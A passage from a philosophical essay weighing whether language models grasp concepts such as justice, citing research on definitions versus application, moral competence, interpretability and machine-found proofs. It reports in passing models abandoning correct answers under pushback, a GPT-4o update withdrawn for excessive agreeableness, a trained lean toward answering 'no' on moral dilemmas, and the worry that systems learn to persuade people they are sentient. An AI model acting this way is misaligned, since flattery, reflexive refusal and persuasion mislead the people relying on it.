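Hume and George would interpret this gap differently. Hume built general ideas out of images, so he would say that a model lacks much of the idea itself if it comes up with "law" and "equality" where a person remembers being cheated. George can't say that, because she denies that concepts are images. But she does require abstract words to lead to something imaginable, and these results suggest that a model's abstract words lead mainly to other words. Neither view settles whether the model can reason correctly about who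 deserves what, which matters more for judging whether it has the concept.

### Defining without applying

The girl could use "unfair" correctly for years before she could define it, whereas models often define a word correctly and then misuse it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time.

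The team then asked the models to use the concepts they had correctly defined. When the models judged whether something was an example of a concept, they were wrong about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. (The paper reports this as 55 per cent, on a scale where 100 means no better than guessing.) The models failed about 40 per cent of the time when they wrote an example or changed one to fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

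Mancoridis and colleagues named this after the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that exams work for people because someone who can answer a few well-chosen questions about a concept almost always understands it. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, the same answers are much weaker evidence that they understand.

The study had no human comparison group, although many students also memorise a definition for an exam without being able to apply it. Some of the psychological examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and such cases are open to dispute. Rhyme is something people hear, so a model's trouble with it may be closer to a blind person's trouble with colour than to a failure to grasp an idea, but that can't explain mistakes in game theory. The researchers partly answered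 the objection about memorising by also requiring correct classifications before they credited a model with a concept. With this stricter requirement, later answers were only modestly better.

They also had models produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, classify it as an example of that concept or not. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32 per cent of the time. For DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, the figure was 2 per cent or less. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed about half of the editing tasks. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on models from 2026.

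None of the 32 concepts was a moral one, but the results are a good reason to give a model little credit for defining "justice" well, since text already contains definitions of it.

### Good verdicts and good reasons

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. Joshua May, a philosopher on the team, says many people prefer a model's moral reasoning to other people's, and even to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist, but he thinks this shows only performance, according to the university news site UAB Reporter (2026).

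The team recommends testing for competence by changing one detail of a case at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if it protects a surprise party. A competent judge should take the party into account and ignore whether the lie was told on a Monday or a Tuesday. The same method would work for the teacher who kept the whole class in. The punishment would still be unfair if the boy had thrown a book instead of a shoe, but not if everyone in the class had thrown one.

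Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, ran a similar test on six leading models, ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard moral stories, which tend to make clear what matters, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. On new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than the ordinary people. Much of applying a notion to a new case is noticing which details matter, and the models did not have to do this in the standard stories.

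Models can also change their verdict when only the wording changes. UAB Reporter quotes the *Nature* team on a study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a short open answer. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that most of the models they tested, unlike people, tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas. Such a model might say "no" when a nurse asks whether she should report a colleague, and "no" again when she asks whether she should keep quiet.

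People's moral judgements aren't entirely steady either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that even professional philosophers judged moral dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them, and nobody concludes that philosophers lack moral concepts. Cheung and her colleagues also traced the lean towards "no" to the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. So a model may have a concept but give unstable verdicts because of a habit of answering. But a verdict that depends on the form of the question is poor evidence that the model has the concept.

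Accepting a correction is also a sign of understanding only in someone who rejects bad objections. The girl gave up her complaint about the rain because her father gave her a reason. A model will usually accept such a correction too, but it may also accept a bad one. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues had models answer questions and then challenged them with remarks such as "Are you sure?". The models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 per cent. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable.

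In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, Menuge (2025) makes a related argument about logic. A student who has followed the proof that a rule of inference is valid will keep to it through months of hearing fallacies, but a model retrained on fallacies would stop following it. Menuge concludes that the model never understood why the rule was true. The comparison isn't quite fair, because retraining changes the model's weights directly, which is more like altering the student's brain than giving her bad arguments. A better test would be to present the fallacies to the model in conversation, without retraining it.

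Dispute is the hardest mark to score, because thoughtful people disagree about justice and a model that disagrees with the majority may not be mistaken. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar therefore propose judging models by whether their moral reasoning is reasonable and consistent, rather than whether they match human verdicts. This standard suits Aristotle's democrats and oligarchs, who disagree about fair shares but can each say what follows from their own principle. A chatbot can set out both positions very well, which shows it knows what people argue about. But to take part in the argument, it would have to hold one position steadily enough that it could be wrong.

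### Inside the model

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model between question and answer. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the company's Claude models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a pattern of activity, in effect a long list of numbers. The team built a tool that measures how strongly a given pattern tends to affect the words the model later produces, averaged over many contexts. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace*, explains that the tool picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words at that moment, whether or not it goes on to say them.

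These patterns make up a small part of the model's activity, but it can use them for many purposes. Once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the patterns, it still wrote fluently but lost its more demanding abilities. They compare the patterns to the brain's "global workspace", a proposed system that makes a few contents available for report and deliberate reasoning while everything else runs automatically.

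This is evidence against the view that models work like Block's imaginary machine, which looks up each reply in a list. In Claude, one internal pattern contributes to answers about both the capital of France and its currency, whereas nothing in Block's machine connects the two answers. Claude is therefore closer to having a concept in Brandom's sense, because the same pattern leads to many different inferences. To show the same for "unjust", researchers would have to find one pattern that leads to conclusions about both what someone deserves and what the teacher owes the class.

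Chlapanis and colleagues looked for another kind of pattern in two small Gemma models from Google. They found some whose strength correlated with people's ratings of how social, emotional or sensory a word is, typically at 0.6 to 0.8. Artificially strengthening a pattern related to social matters made the model list more social properties, so the pattern affected what the model wrote and wasn't merely a by-product. However, some of these patterns also responded to words outside their category, so they don't match human concepts exactly.

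Neither study shows that the patterns mean what the words mean to us. Anthropic's tool identifies a pattern by the words it makes likely, so it can't show whether the "France" pattern is about the country or only about the word "France". Hugging Face's *J-Space* points out that the result also doesn't show whether Claude has experiences. A Thomist would also object that a pattern in a material thing can't be a universal, but this has the same weakness as George's argument from the imagined dog.

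### Can a word refer to what its user has never met?

Menuge holds that a model's words aren't about anything, since the model can predict "mat" after "the cat sat on the" without knowing what a cat is. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point in 2020 with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. By listening to the islanders' messages, it learns to imitate one of them. But when the other writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across bears or sticks. A current chatbot could give plenty of advice about bears, but it would have learned that advice from people's words, as the octopus learned to imitate the islander, without ever encountering a bear.

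Human speakers, however, also refer to many things they have never met. Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell the two apart. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to models. People wrote the texts a model learns from, and many of those people had seen elms, so the model's word "elm" may get its reference from theirs.

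Saul Kripke, who held a similar view of names, added that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. The main disagreement is over whether a model meets this condition. Its training pushes it to use "elm" as people do, which has much the same effect as the intention. But a person with that intention would also want to know if she had been using the word for the wrong tree, and it is much less clear that a model would.

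(The cognitive scientist Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, draws a more radical conclusion. He thinks models show that words work by leading to more words, images and actions, in people too, and not by pointing at the world. That would put models and people on the same footing, but it leaves unexplained why someone sent out for red apples so seldom comes back with green ones.)

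If speakers can borrow a word's reference from other people, they do so differently for "red" and "justice". A blind speaker's use of "red" depends on people who can see red things, and she defers to them. Nobody can see justice, so "justice" can't depend on other people in that way. People learn about justice from examples, reasons and arguments, most of which can be written down. A text-only model may therefore have access to a larger share of what people use to understand "justice" than of what they use to understand "red".

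George would object that notions like justice depend indirectly on things we can sense. The girl began with shares of cake, and if "cake" means nothing to a model, a notion built on sharing cake has no foundation. This is a serious objection, but the girl could have learned as much from marbles or turns on a swing. In each case, somebody wants a thing and gets less of it than she should. So, for "justice", a text-only model may most clearly lack the experience of wanting something and losing out, more than any particular sense. A camera would let the model see cakes but wouldn't give it that experience. Chlapanis and colleagues also found that the models left out feelings and inner states.

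A tenant's legal right to stay in her flat exists partly because of the wording of a lease and a statute. A model that has read them has encountered some of what creates the right, perhaps more of it than the tenant has. With moral rights, such as a right not to be tortured, the model is in the same position as with justice. Many people think souls don't exist. If they are correct, "soul" refers to nothing even when George uses it, yet she plainly has the notion. So a model's failure to refer to souls wouldn't by itself show that it lacks the notion.

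Menuge also argues that no purely physical system could ever grasp logical relations or numbers. He says these don't exist in space or time, so they can't interact with a computer. By the same reasoning they can't interact with a brain. Menuge accepts this and concludes that humans must have an immaterial part. But he would still have to explain how an immaterial mind could grasp logical relations and numbers. This was less of a problem for Aristotle, who thought that what it is to be a cat exists in cats rather than outside space and time.

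### A model on its own soul

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published conversations in which the company's model LaMDA said that it had a soul and described how it had come to feel that it did. Lemoine took this as evidence that LaMDA was a person. But he had told it that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and a program trained to continue a conversation would naturally produce replies consistent with that assumption.

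Developers now influence what models say on this subject much more directly. In 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published rules for model behaviour, barred its models from making confident claims about whether they are conscious. A model that calls the question open may be following such a rule, and a model from a company with a different rule would answer differently. So when a model argues for its own rights or denies having any, that is weak evidence of whether it grasps what a right is.

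A model's answers about other people's rights are better evidence. Developers shape those answers too, as the lean towards "no" shows, but they can't have decided in advance how the model should answer questions about every tenant, patient or prisoner. Suppose someone asks whether a monk who takes a vow of silence has lost his right to speak. A good answer would be that he still has the right and has promised not to use it. Speaking might therefore break his promise, but nobody else may gag him. If the user adds that the abbot has locked him in a cell to help him keep the vow, the model should answer that locking him up is wrong, without being told that the cell matters, and should keep to that answer when the user asks whether it is sure.

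## Does a pass count for as much when the machine learned from human talk?

If a chimpanzee at a keyboard typed that the monk still has his right to speak and has only promised not to use it, nearly everyone who had ruled out a hoax would conclude that the chimpanzee could think. When a language model gives the same answer, many people conclude very little. Treating the two differently can be reasonable, because how strongly a pass counts as evidence of thinking depends on how often something that doesn't think would also pass.

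### The same words from an ape and a model

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose we give any new candidate, ape or machine, a 10 per cent chance of being able to think, and thinkers pass George's tests 90 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 candidates, we would expect 1,000 to be thinkers and 900 of those to pass. How much a pass counts for then depends on how many of the other 9,000 also pass.

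An ape that can't think has almost no way to produce sensible talk about rights. If 0.1 per cent of the 9,000 unthinking apes pass, 9 of them pass along with the 900 thinkers, and a pass raises the probability of thought from 10 to 99 per cent. But a machine trained to continue human writing may produce such talk whether or not it thinks. If 80 per cent of 9,000 unthinking machines pass, 7,200 of them pass along with the 900 thinkers, and a pass raises the probability only to 11 per cent.

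| | Ape | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of thought before the test | 10% | 10% |
| A thinker passes | 90% of the time | 90% of the time |
| A non-thinker passes | 0.1% of the time | 80% of the time |
| Probability of thought after a pass | 99% | 11% |
| Probability of thought after a fail | About 1% | About 5% |

More passes don't help the model much. Ten passes on ten unrelated tests would bring it to about 27 per cent, but George's tests are related. If training on human writing explains why a model talks well about rights, it probably also explains why it talks well about souls.

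Nobody has measured the 80 per cent. To measure it, researchers would need a set of machines they already knew didn't think. Much of the argument about language models is about how high this number is, even when nobody mentions probabilities.

Apes sometimes copy people too. Nim's teachers thought he was making sentences until Terrace's team compared his signs with what the teachers had just signed. The source of his signs was on the same tape, a few seconds earlier, whereas the sources of a model's answer are scattered through an enormous body of text, and the answer usually doesn't repeat any of them word for word.

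### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this difficulty the gaming problem. They raised it about sentience, the capacity to feel things such as pleasure and pain, not about thought. According to a 2023 essay on YFile, the news site of Andrews's university, scientists have no single decisive test for sentience in animals, so they look for many different markers in behaviour and in the body.

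One such marker is a willingness to trade pain against something else. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported that hermit crabs given small electric shocks inside their shells were less likely to leave a kind of shell they preferred. A simple reflex should not depend on the quality of the shell.

Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, including Birch, tried something similar with language models in 2024. They told the models to score as many points as possible, but said that the option with the most points would also bring pain of a certain intensity. Several models gave up points once the stated pain was intense enough. The pain was only a word in the instructions. People have written a great deal about giving things up to avoid pain, so a model could learn to make this choice without feeling any. The researchers did not claim that the result showed sentience.

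Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* describes two rival explanations for such markers. The system may be sentient, or it may have learned to persuade us that it is. Birch says in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI* that nobody has to worry that a mouse knows what humans find persuasive.

The Ethics Blog (2025) notes that developers train these systems on human data to reflect human traits, so a system with no wish to deceive anybody would show the markers too. The argument therefore doesn't require the intent that words like "gaming" and "persuade" suggest. The blog also says that such markers can't count as evidence at all, which is too strong. A pass would be worthless only if non-thinkers passed exactly as often as thinkers, and in the example above it moved the probability from 10 to 11 per cent.

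The problem is also more serious for feeling than for thought. Anyone can write a convincing complaint about toothache without having toothache, but a model can't regularly give correct answers to new problems unless something in it, or in what it learned from, gets them right. Even an imitation of a proof is a proof if every step is valid. Training on human talk easily explains why a model sounds thoughtful, but much less easily how it could reach correct conclusions that nobody has written down.

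### Neither thinking nor sensing

George's method also assumes that its subject senses, which is safe to assume of animals. She infers thought only when sensing can't explain the behaviour. An ape certainly senses, so the only open question is whether it also thinks.

Sensing cannot explain how a text-only model converses, because the model has never seen a wolf or a termite nest and has no stored images to combine. If thinking and sensing were the only possible explanations, every chatbot that could hold a conversation would be a thinker.

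On Aquinas's account, people think and sense, sheep only sense, and angels think without sensing. A book does neither, although it is full of the signs of thought. A text-only model does not sense, so it would have to resemble either an angel or a book, and a Thomist would presumably say a book.

The Aristotelian tradition has an account of objects whose meaning or order comes from human minds. In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle calls spoken words signs of what is in the soul, and written words signs of spoken ones, so the words on a page mean something because of what people think. Aquinas similarly observes that a clock moves in an orderly way, as though it had reason, but the reason belongs to whoever made it. In *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to the Pontifical Academy of St. Thomas Aquinas, Pakaluk (2026) applies this approach to AI, which he says understands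 nothing itself but "predicts the speech of those who do".

One important difference between a language model and a book is that the model can answer questions. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words seem to understand what they say, but only repeat themselves when questioned. When the user adds that the abbot has locked the monk in a cell, a model can reply with a sentence that nobody has ever written. A model also differs from a clock, because a clockmaker can explain why the hands point where they do, while engineers generally can't say how a model got from the detail about the cell to its answer.

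A Thomist can still say that the understanding belongs to thousands of writers, each of whom supplied a little. This is plausible for the monk example, since people have written a great deal about vows, rights and imprisonment. It becomes less plausible the further a correct answer is from anything people had already worked out.

### Does performance show intelligence?

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have human-level intelligence. The article is Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its main steps. The argument runs roughly as follows:

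1. Humans have general intelligence, which means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. We credit other people with it because of how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
3. We should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current models do well across a wide range of such tasks.
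5. The best explanation is that they are intelligent.

Erika Johnson, writing for the researchers' university, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The researchers say models have reached both. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which the researchers don't demand because hardly any humans achieve them.

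The American Thomist Edward Feser replied within days. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues from what intelligence is and how computers work:

1. Intelligence consists in forming concepts, joining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. Skill in mathematics or language results from intelligence but isn't what intelligence is.
2. Computers process words according to their physical properties, not their meanings.
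3. The physical properties of words usually go with particular meanings, so a program can produce text that makes sense without grasping any of it.
4. Such a design can therefore only simulate intelligence, just as a stage magician's methods can only simulate magic.

Feser denies that he and the San Diego researchers are offering rival explanations of the same evidence. He says we know from the kind of methods Penn and Teller use that they are only simulating magic, and that nobody proposes this as the best explanation of their show.

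Feser is right that the definition in *Nature* is too broad for this argument. If intelligence means only being able to do the tasks, it can't explain why the models do them. A machine that grasped no universals might still be intelligent in that sense, so the conclusion wouldn't contradict George.

Feser's own argument depends mostly on the claim about physical properties. But nerve cells also respond only to the chemical and electrical properties of signals, not to their meaning. If nothing made of such parts can understand, brains can't understand either. Feser accepts this because he believes the human intellect is immaterial, but anyone who doubts that has little reason to accept his argument about computers.

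Feser's comparison with magic doesn't help him much. We know that a magician's methods can't produce magic because nothing can. In other cases, an artificial version does the real thing, as an artificial heart does when it pumps blood. A simulated storm, by contrast, doesn't make anyone wet. Feser would have to show that thinking is more like a storm than like pumping blood.

With the invented numbers, Feser starts machines at a probability of zero, so no performance could raise it. Yet he also says that programs reveal their lack of understanding when people trip them up, and that programs that can no longer be tripped up are only better simulations. He shouldn't count failures as evidence for his view if no success could count against it. Chen and colleagues object to "hypotheses that retreat before each new success", but this objection doesn't apply to Feser's main argument, which doesn't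 predict that machines will fail at anything.

The weakest step in the San Diego argument is the demand that we judge machines just as we judge people. Commenting at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that an inference to the best explanation has to use everything we know, including how a thing was made. In a grocery store, we can normally recognize fruit at a glance. If we knew that many people had spent a lot of time making fake fruit, a glance would no longer be enough, and it wouldn't be prejudice to say so.

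Chen and colleagues reply in advance that we credit individual people with intelligence on much weaker evidence. We do, but only because we already know that people in general are intelligent. They also mention Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They are right that his disability did not reduce his intelligence, but nobody relied on the text alone to find out whether he could think.

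Maudlin's objection makes models' behaviour weaker evidence of thinking, but it is still evidence. A long list of tasks helps the San Diego researchers only if it includes some that an unthinking machine trained on human writing would usually fail, and pleasant conversation clearly isn't one of those.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) proposes a stricter rule. He argues that the known mechanism of language models is enough to explain their behaviour, and that nobody should credit them with intelligence unless they do something it can't fully explain. No computer could meet this standard, because everything a computer does results from its mechanism. If neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely, people might not meet it either.

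It is also debatable how much anyone knows about the mechanism. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego researchers, says in Johnson's article that they lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged. Engineers know the training procedure and can read every weight, but this explains a model's answer about the monk roughly as well as a list of every nerve cell in a friend's brain would explain her answer.

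### Seeing why something must be true

Menuge tries to say more exactly what a model would be missing. In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, he claims that models can find true rules but have no insight into why those rules are true.

His example is modus ponens, a rule of logic. If it rains, the street gets wet, and it is raining, so the street gets wet. An argument of this form can never lead from truths to a falsehood, whatever its subject. The fallacy of affirming the consequent looks similar. If it rains, the street gets wet, and the street is wet, so it has rained. This conclusion may be false, because the street could be wet from somebody washing a car.

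Menuge says a model learns modus ponens because the rule is common in its training texts. If those texts had been full of a fallacy instead, the same method would have led it to the fallacy. So the model is right only by accident, like someone who checks a stopped clock when it happens to show the correct time. More generally, he argues that models can't justify a claim that something must be true in every case, because they learn from examples.

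The obvious reply is that people learn from others too. A child picks up "if" and "so" from adults, and if everyone around her had used "if" to mean "only if", she would accept some arguments that we reject. Chen and colleagues make the broader claim that all intelligence has to extract structure from correlations, which a post on Bubbles takes as its title and questions. The reply shows that learning a rule from people who happened to be right doesn't prevent insight, though it doesn't show that models have insight.

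Menuge himself says that a student may use modus ponens for some time before she comes to understand it, for example by working through a truth table. So we should judge a model by whether it can take this later step, not by where it first came across the rule.

The broken clock is also a poor comparison for recent models. Developers now train many of them on problems with checkable answers as well as on human text. DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model partly by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics. A model that kept affirming the consequent would get many such problems wrong, so the training would make it less likely to commit the fallacy. Developers could instead teach a model bad logic by rewarding wrong answers, just as adults could teach a child bad logic.

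Being reliably right is still not the same as seeing why. Menuge offers infinite loops as another case where people see something that machines don't. The index of a colleague's book had the entries "Infinite loop: see vicious circle" and "Vicious circle: see infinite loop". A human reader realises that the entries point to each other and stops, whereas a program that keeps calling itself runs until something outside it intervenes. Menuge thinks that stopping requires self-awareness.

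But the reader is following a loop in a text, while the computer is stuck in a loop in its own workings. A fairer comparison would be to show a chatbot the two entries and ask what would happen to someone who followed them. The chatbot wouldn't need to escape from its own program to explain the joke. People can't always escape from loops in their own workings either, since noticing an epileptic seizure isn't enough to stop it.

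### Theorems nobody had written down

George set aside one test, taking a position and giving a reason, as too demanding, but for a machine that learned from human talk it is more useful than her test by conversation. She based the more demanding test on the idea that creatures with universal concepts can put propositions together and draw conclusions about "things hitherto unknown". A child's conclusion only has to be new to her. A model's conclusion may have been in its training text, so the clearest test is a conclusion that was new to everybody. Mathematics is a good place to look for one because other people can check the result.

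Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Finding them was useful, but it is also what one would expect if models only pass on what people have written.

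A better case came in January 2026, when the language model GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic that writes computer-checkable proofs, solved Erdős problem 728, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. A computer check shows that the steps prove the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement expresses what mathematicians wanted to know. The mathematician Terence Tao reported that nobody had found the result in earlier papers, although people had proved similar results by similar methods.

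A single correct proof of something new refutes the claim that models only repeat or paraphrase what people have written. The model may instead be imitating how mathematicians argue, which it learned from text, but graduate students also learn by imitation. A student who imitates her teacher's way of proving things so well that she proves something he couldn't is reasoning.

A better sceptical reply is that machines reached unknown results long before anyone thought they might be reasoning. A pocket calculator does so whenever someone multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s. The conjecture was that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". EQP found the proof by combining equations according to fixed rules for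 about eight days, and hardly anyone concluded that it understood algebra.

So a new result isn't enough to show thought. But people designed the rules that EQP and the calculator follow, knowing that each step would be correct, and put the problems into the right form. Nobody wrote such rules for GPT-5.2. It can take a problem in ordinary English, choose an approach, explain why it should work, and then discuss the monk. George asked for a creature that takes positions and gives reasons, which is much more than EQP did.

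Menuge would probably call the new proofs clever recombinations. He argues that models can only recombine the products of human creativity, whereas people can use universal concepts to find possibilities that don't derive from anything that already exists. Tao's remark about similar methods is consistent with calling the proofs recombinations, but most theorems that people prove also fit that description.

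An unthinking model trained on human text should find it much harder to prove a new theorem than to make small talk, so the figure of 80 per cent is far too high for this test. Nobody knows the right figure, but it doesn't have to be tiny to matter. If unthinking models passed 10 per cent of the time and the rest of the example stayed the same, a pass would raise the probability of thought from 10 to 50 per cent. By George's own criteria, verified new mathematics is better evidence of thought in models than any conversation so far.

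### What the tradition would give up

Adler promised to concede that matter can think if a machine ever conversed as people do. In 2020, after five more decades of AI research, an engineer and a scholar of medieval philosophy refined his criterion using the classical definitions of perceptual and conceptual thought. They applied it to a piece of computer-written prose and to computer-generated art, and found no clear evidence of concepts in either. But they left the question open and thought better evidence might come soon.

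They expected this to depend partly on which theory of consciousness prevails. If global workspace theory is right, a computer could qualify, and the patterns Anthropic found in Claude could count as evidence. According to a rival, integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness whatever program it runs. The revision therefore makes the condition for Adler's promise harder to meet, since he required only a conversation and not agreement among neuroscientists.

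In *Comment: Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal *New Blackfriars*, the Dominican friar Robert Verrill (2023) says that people need an immaterial intellect to recognise when a conclusion necessarily follows from its premises. He wouldn't expect anything entirely material to manage this in every situation. The ChatGPT of the time struggled with it, especially when a valid argument had a false premise, such as "all fish can sing, and a trout is a fish, so a trout can sing". He concedes that if later versions mastered this ability, it would surely challenge the traditional arguments that the intellect is immaterial and that the soul can exist without the body.

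Verrill says unusually plainly what would count against his own view, but whether a machine can meet his condition depends on which arguments he means by "in every situation". For arguments built only from "not", "and", "or" and "if", a short program can check every combination of true and false and so never get one wrong, given enough time. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can do the same for every argument that also contains "all" and "some". So machines met Verrill's condition decades ago if he means only the simpler logic. If he means the other arguments too, no computer can ever meet it, and there is no sign that people can either.

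Verrill was probably thinking of arguments in ordinary language. People find some of these hard too. In 1983 Jonathan Evans and colleagues reported that students accepted 89 per cent of valid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but only 56 per cent when it wasn't. It would be fair to compare models with someone who has studied logic. Current models may be nearly that good, since a model that often misjudged what follows from what could hardly help find new proofs that a computer can verify. If so, the challenge Verrill described has already begun. Feser could still say that such a model only simulates recognising that an argument is valid. But then people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones can't by itself show that their intellect is immaterial.

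Pakaluk instead looks for the difference in how people respond to their own contradictions. Someone who realises that he has contradicted himself about something important may be ashamed and may even change his life. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus blushes when Socrates refutes him. Pakaluk says that an AI will affirm a contradiction if a user needs one as a step in a discussion, so nothing requires it to avoid contradictions.

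That argument is too quick, because a teacher can write a contradiction on the board to show what is wrong with it without contradicting herself. But Pakaluk is mainly interested in whether a speaker cares whether what he says is true. Talk alone can't easily show that, because people have written plenty of embarrassed admissions and a model can write one too. If Pakaluk is right, nothing a machine says can count against the tradition, but we also have to give up George's hope of finding thinkers by listening to them.

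### The offer of rights

George's offer to secure rights for any animal that could argue for them seemed safe in 2003, because no ape had ever argued for anything, and one that argued for rights would almost certainly have been thinking. A language model will now argue for rights when asked, and will argue against them just as readily.

A chatbot's willingness to argue either side doesn't prove that it isn't thinking, since barristers do the same. But a barrister speaks for a client, whereas George was presumably imagining an animal that spoke for itself and its kind. A chatbot asked for the best arguments for animal rights is serving the user's aim. A model that raised the subject unprompted would be more interesting, but it might do so because it had learned from many stories about robots that demand their freedom.

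George made her offer only to animals, so she owes a chatbot nothing. But she could hardly rest her case on that, because she allows that a being with a somewhat different body from ours might have an intellect. A better reason for treating the two cases differently is how the argument was produced. If Hiasl, the chimpanzee in the Austrian court case, had typed out a good argument for his own rights, she should have kept her promise, even if a chatbot could write the same argument word for word. But if a keeper turned out to have drilled him to press those keys in that order, she would have owed him nothing.

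## Could the tests be rebuilt so that imitation is not enough?

Someone who suspected Hiasl's keeper of drilling him could send the keeper away and ask Hiasl an unrehearsed question. That is harder with a language model, because any drilling happened during training, and the training text covers almost every question a tester would think of. Researchers can still make the tests harder to pass by imitation by withholding a notion from the training text, inventing a notion that no text contains, removing any reward for asking questions, or examining how the model produces its answers.

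### Withholding the notion

In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test of this kind in the Scientific American article *Is Anyone Home?*. It was meant to detect consciousness, that is, whether it feels like anything to be the system. They noted that nearly every adult easily follows stories in which minds swap bodies, leave them or survive death, and argued that a system with no experience of its own would find such ideas extremely hard to understand.

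The testers keep the system "boxed in", without internet access or any information about consciousness and the brain. They then question it in writing, at four levels:

- whether it thinks of itself as anything more than its physical self
- how well it handles ideas such as body-swapping or an afterlife
- whether it can discuss philosophical problems about consciousness
- whether it comes up with such ideas by itself

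A system that did well would, on their view, be conscious. A failure would show little, because infants and animals would fail too.

The method carries over to thought quite well. "Soul" is one of George's words, and if a model arrived at the notion without reading about it, that would be much better evidence of thought than if it had read Aquinas. Take again a candidate with a 10 per cent chance of being able to think. Suppose that withholding the notion cuts the share of non-thinkers who pass from 80 per cent to 1 per cent, but makes the test so hard that only 30 per cent of thinkers pass. A pass then raises the probability that the candidate can think to 77 per cent, while a failure lowers it only to about 7 per cent.

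Schneider and Turner expect a conscious system to pass their test because they assume it can draw on its own experience. That reason applies less well to a word like "justice", since nobody learns what justice is by looking inward. A thinker would have to work it out from cases, so the testers must leave it enough of them.

One of two objections that Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) make in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* is that the system has to know enough to understand the questions but not enough to fake the answers. For example, one of Schneider's sample questions is whether the system could survive the permanent deletion of its program. To answer, the system needs to know words like "survive" and perhaps "sad". It might then link deletion with death and death with sadness, and say that it would be sad.

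They call their main objection the audience problem. People want such a test because they suspect that a machine could talk convincingly about consciousness without having the right structure inside. Boxing the machine in doesn't change its structure, so a pass shouldn't reassure them. People without this suspicion didn't need the test. Bishop (2018), whose reply *Is Anyone Home?* has the same title as the original article, shares the suspicion and is generally sceptical that computation can produce consciousness.

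On the question of thought, Feser belongs to the same audience, since removing some texts wouldn't change how a computer processes words. But many people doubt language models for the narrower reason that their words came from human writers. Withholding the notion addresses that doubt, so the audience problem is much less serious for these people. Udell and Schwitzgebel allow for such cases when they say a doubter might be persuaded if the original worry was specific enough.

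Schneider still recommended the test for systems that have not yet learned about consciousness from human text in her 2025 Scientific American article, *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?* She did not report that anyone had run it. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers asked whether anybody could build a language model that describes features of consciousness without training on anything close to the subject.

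### Models with gaps in their reading

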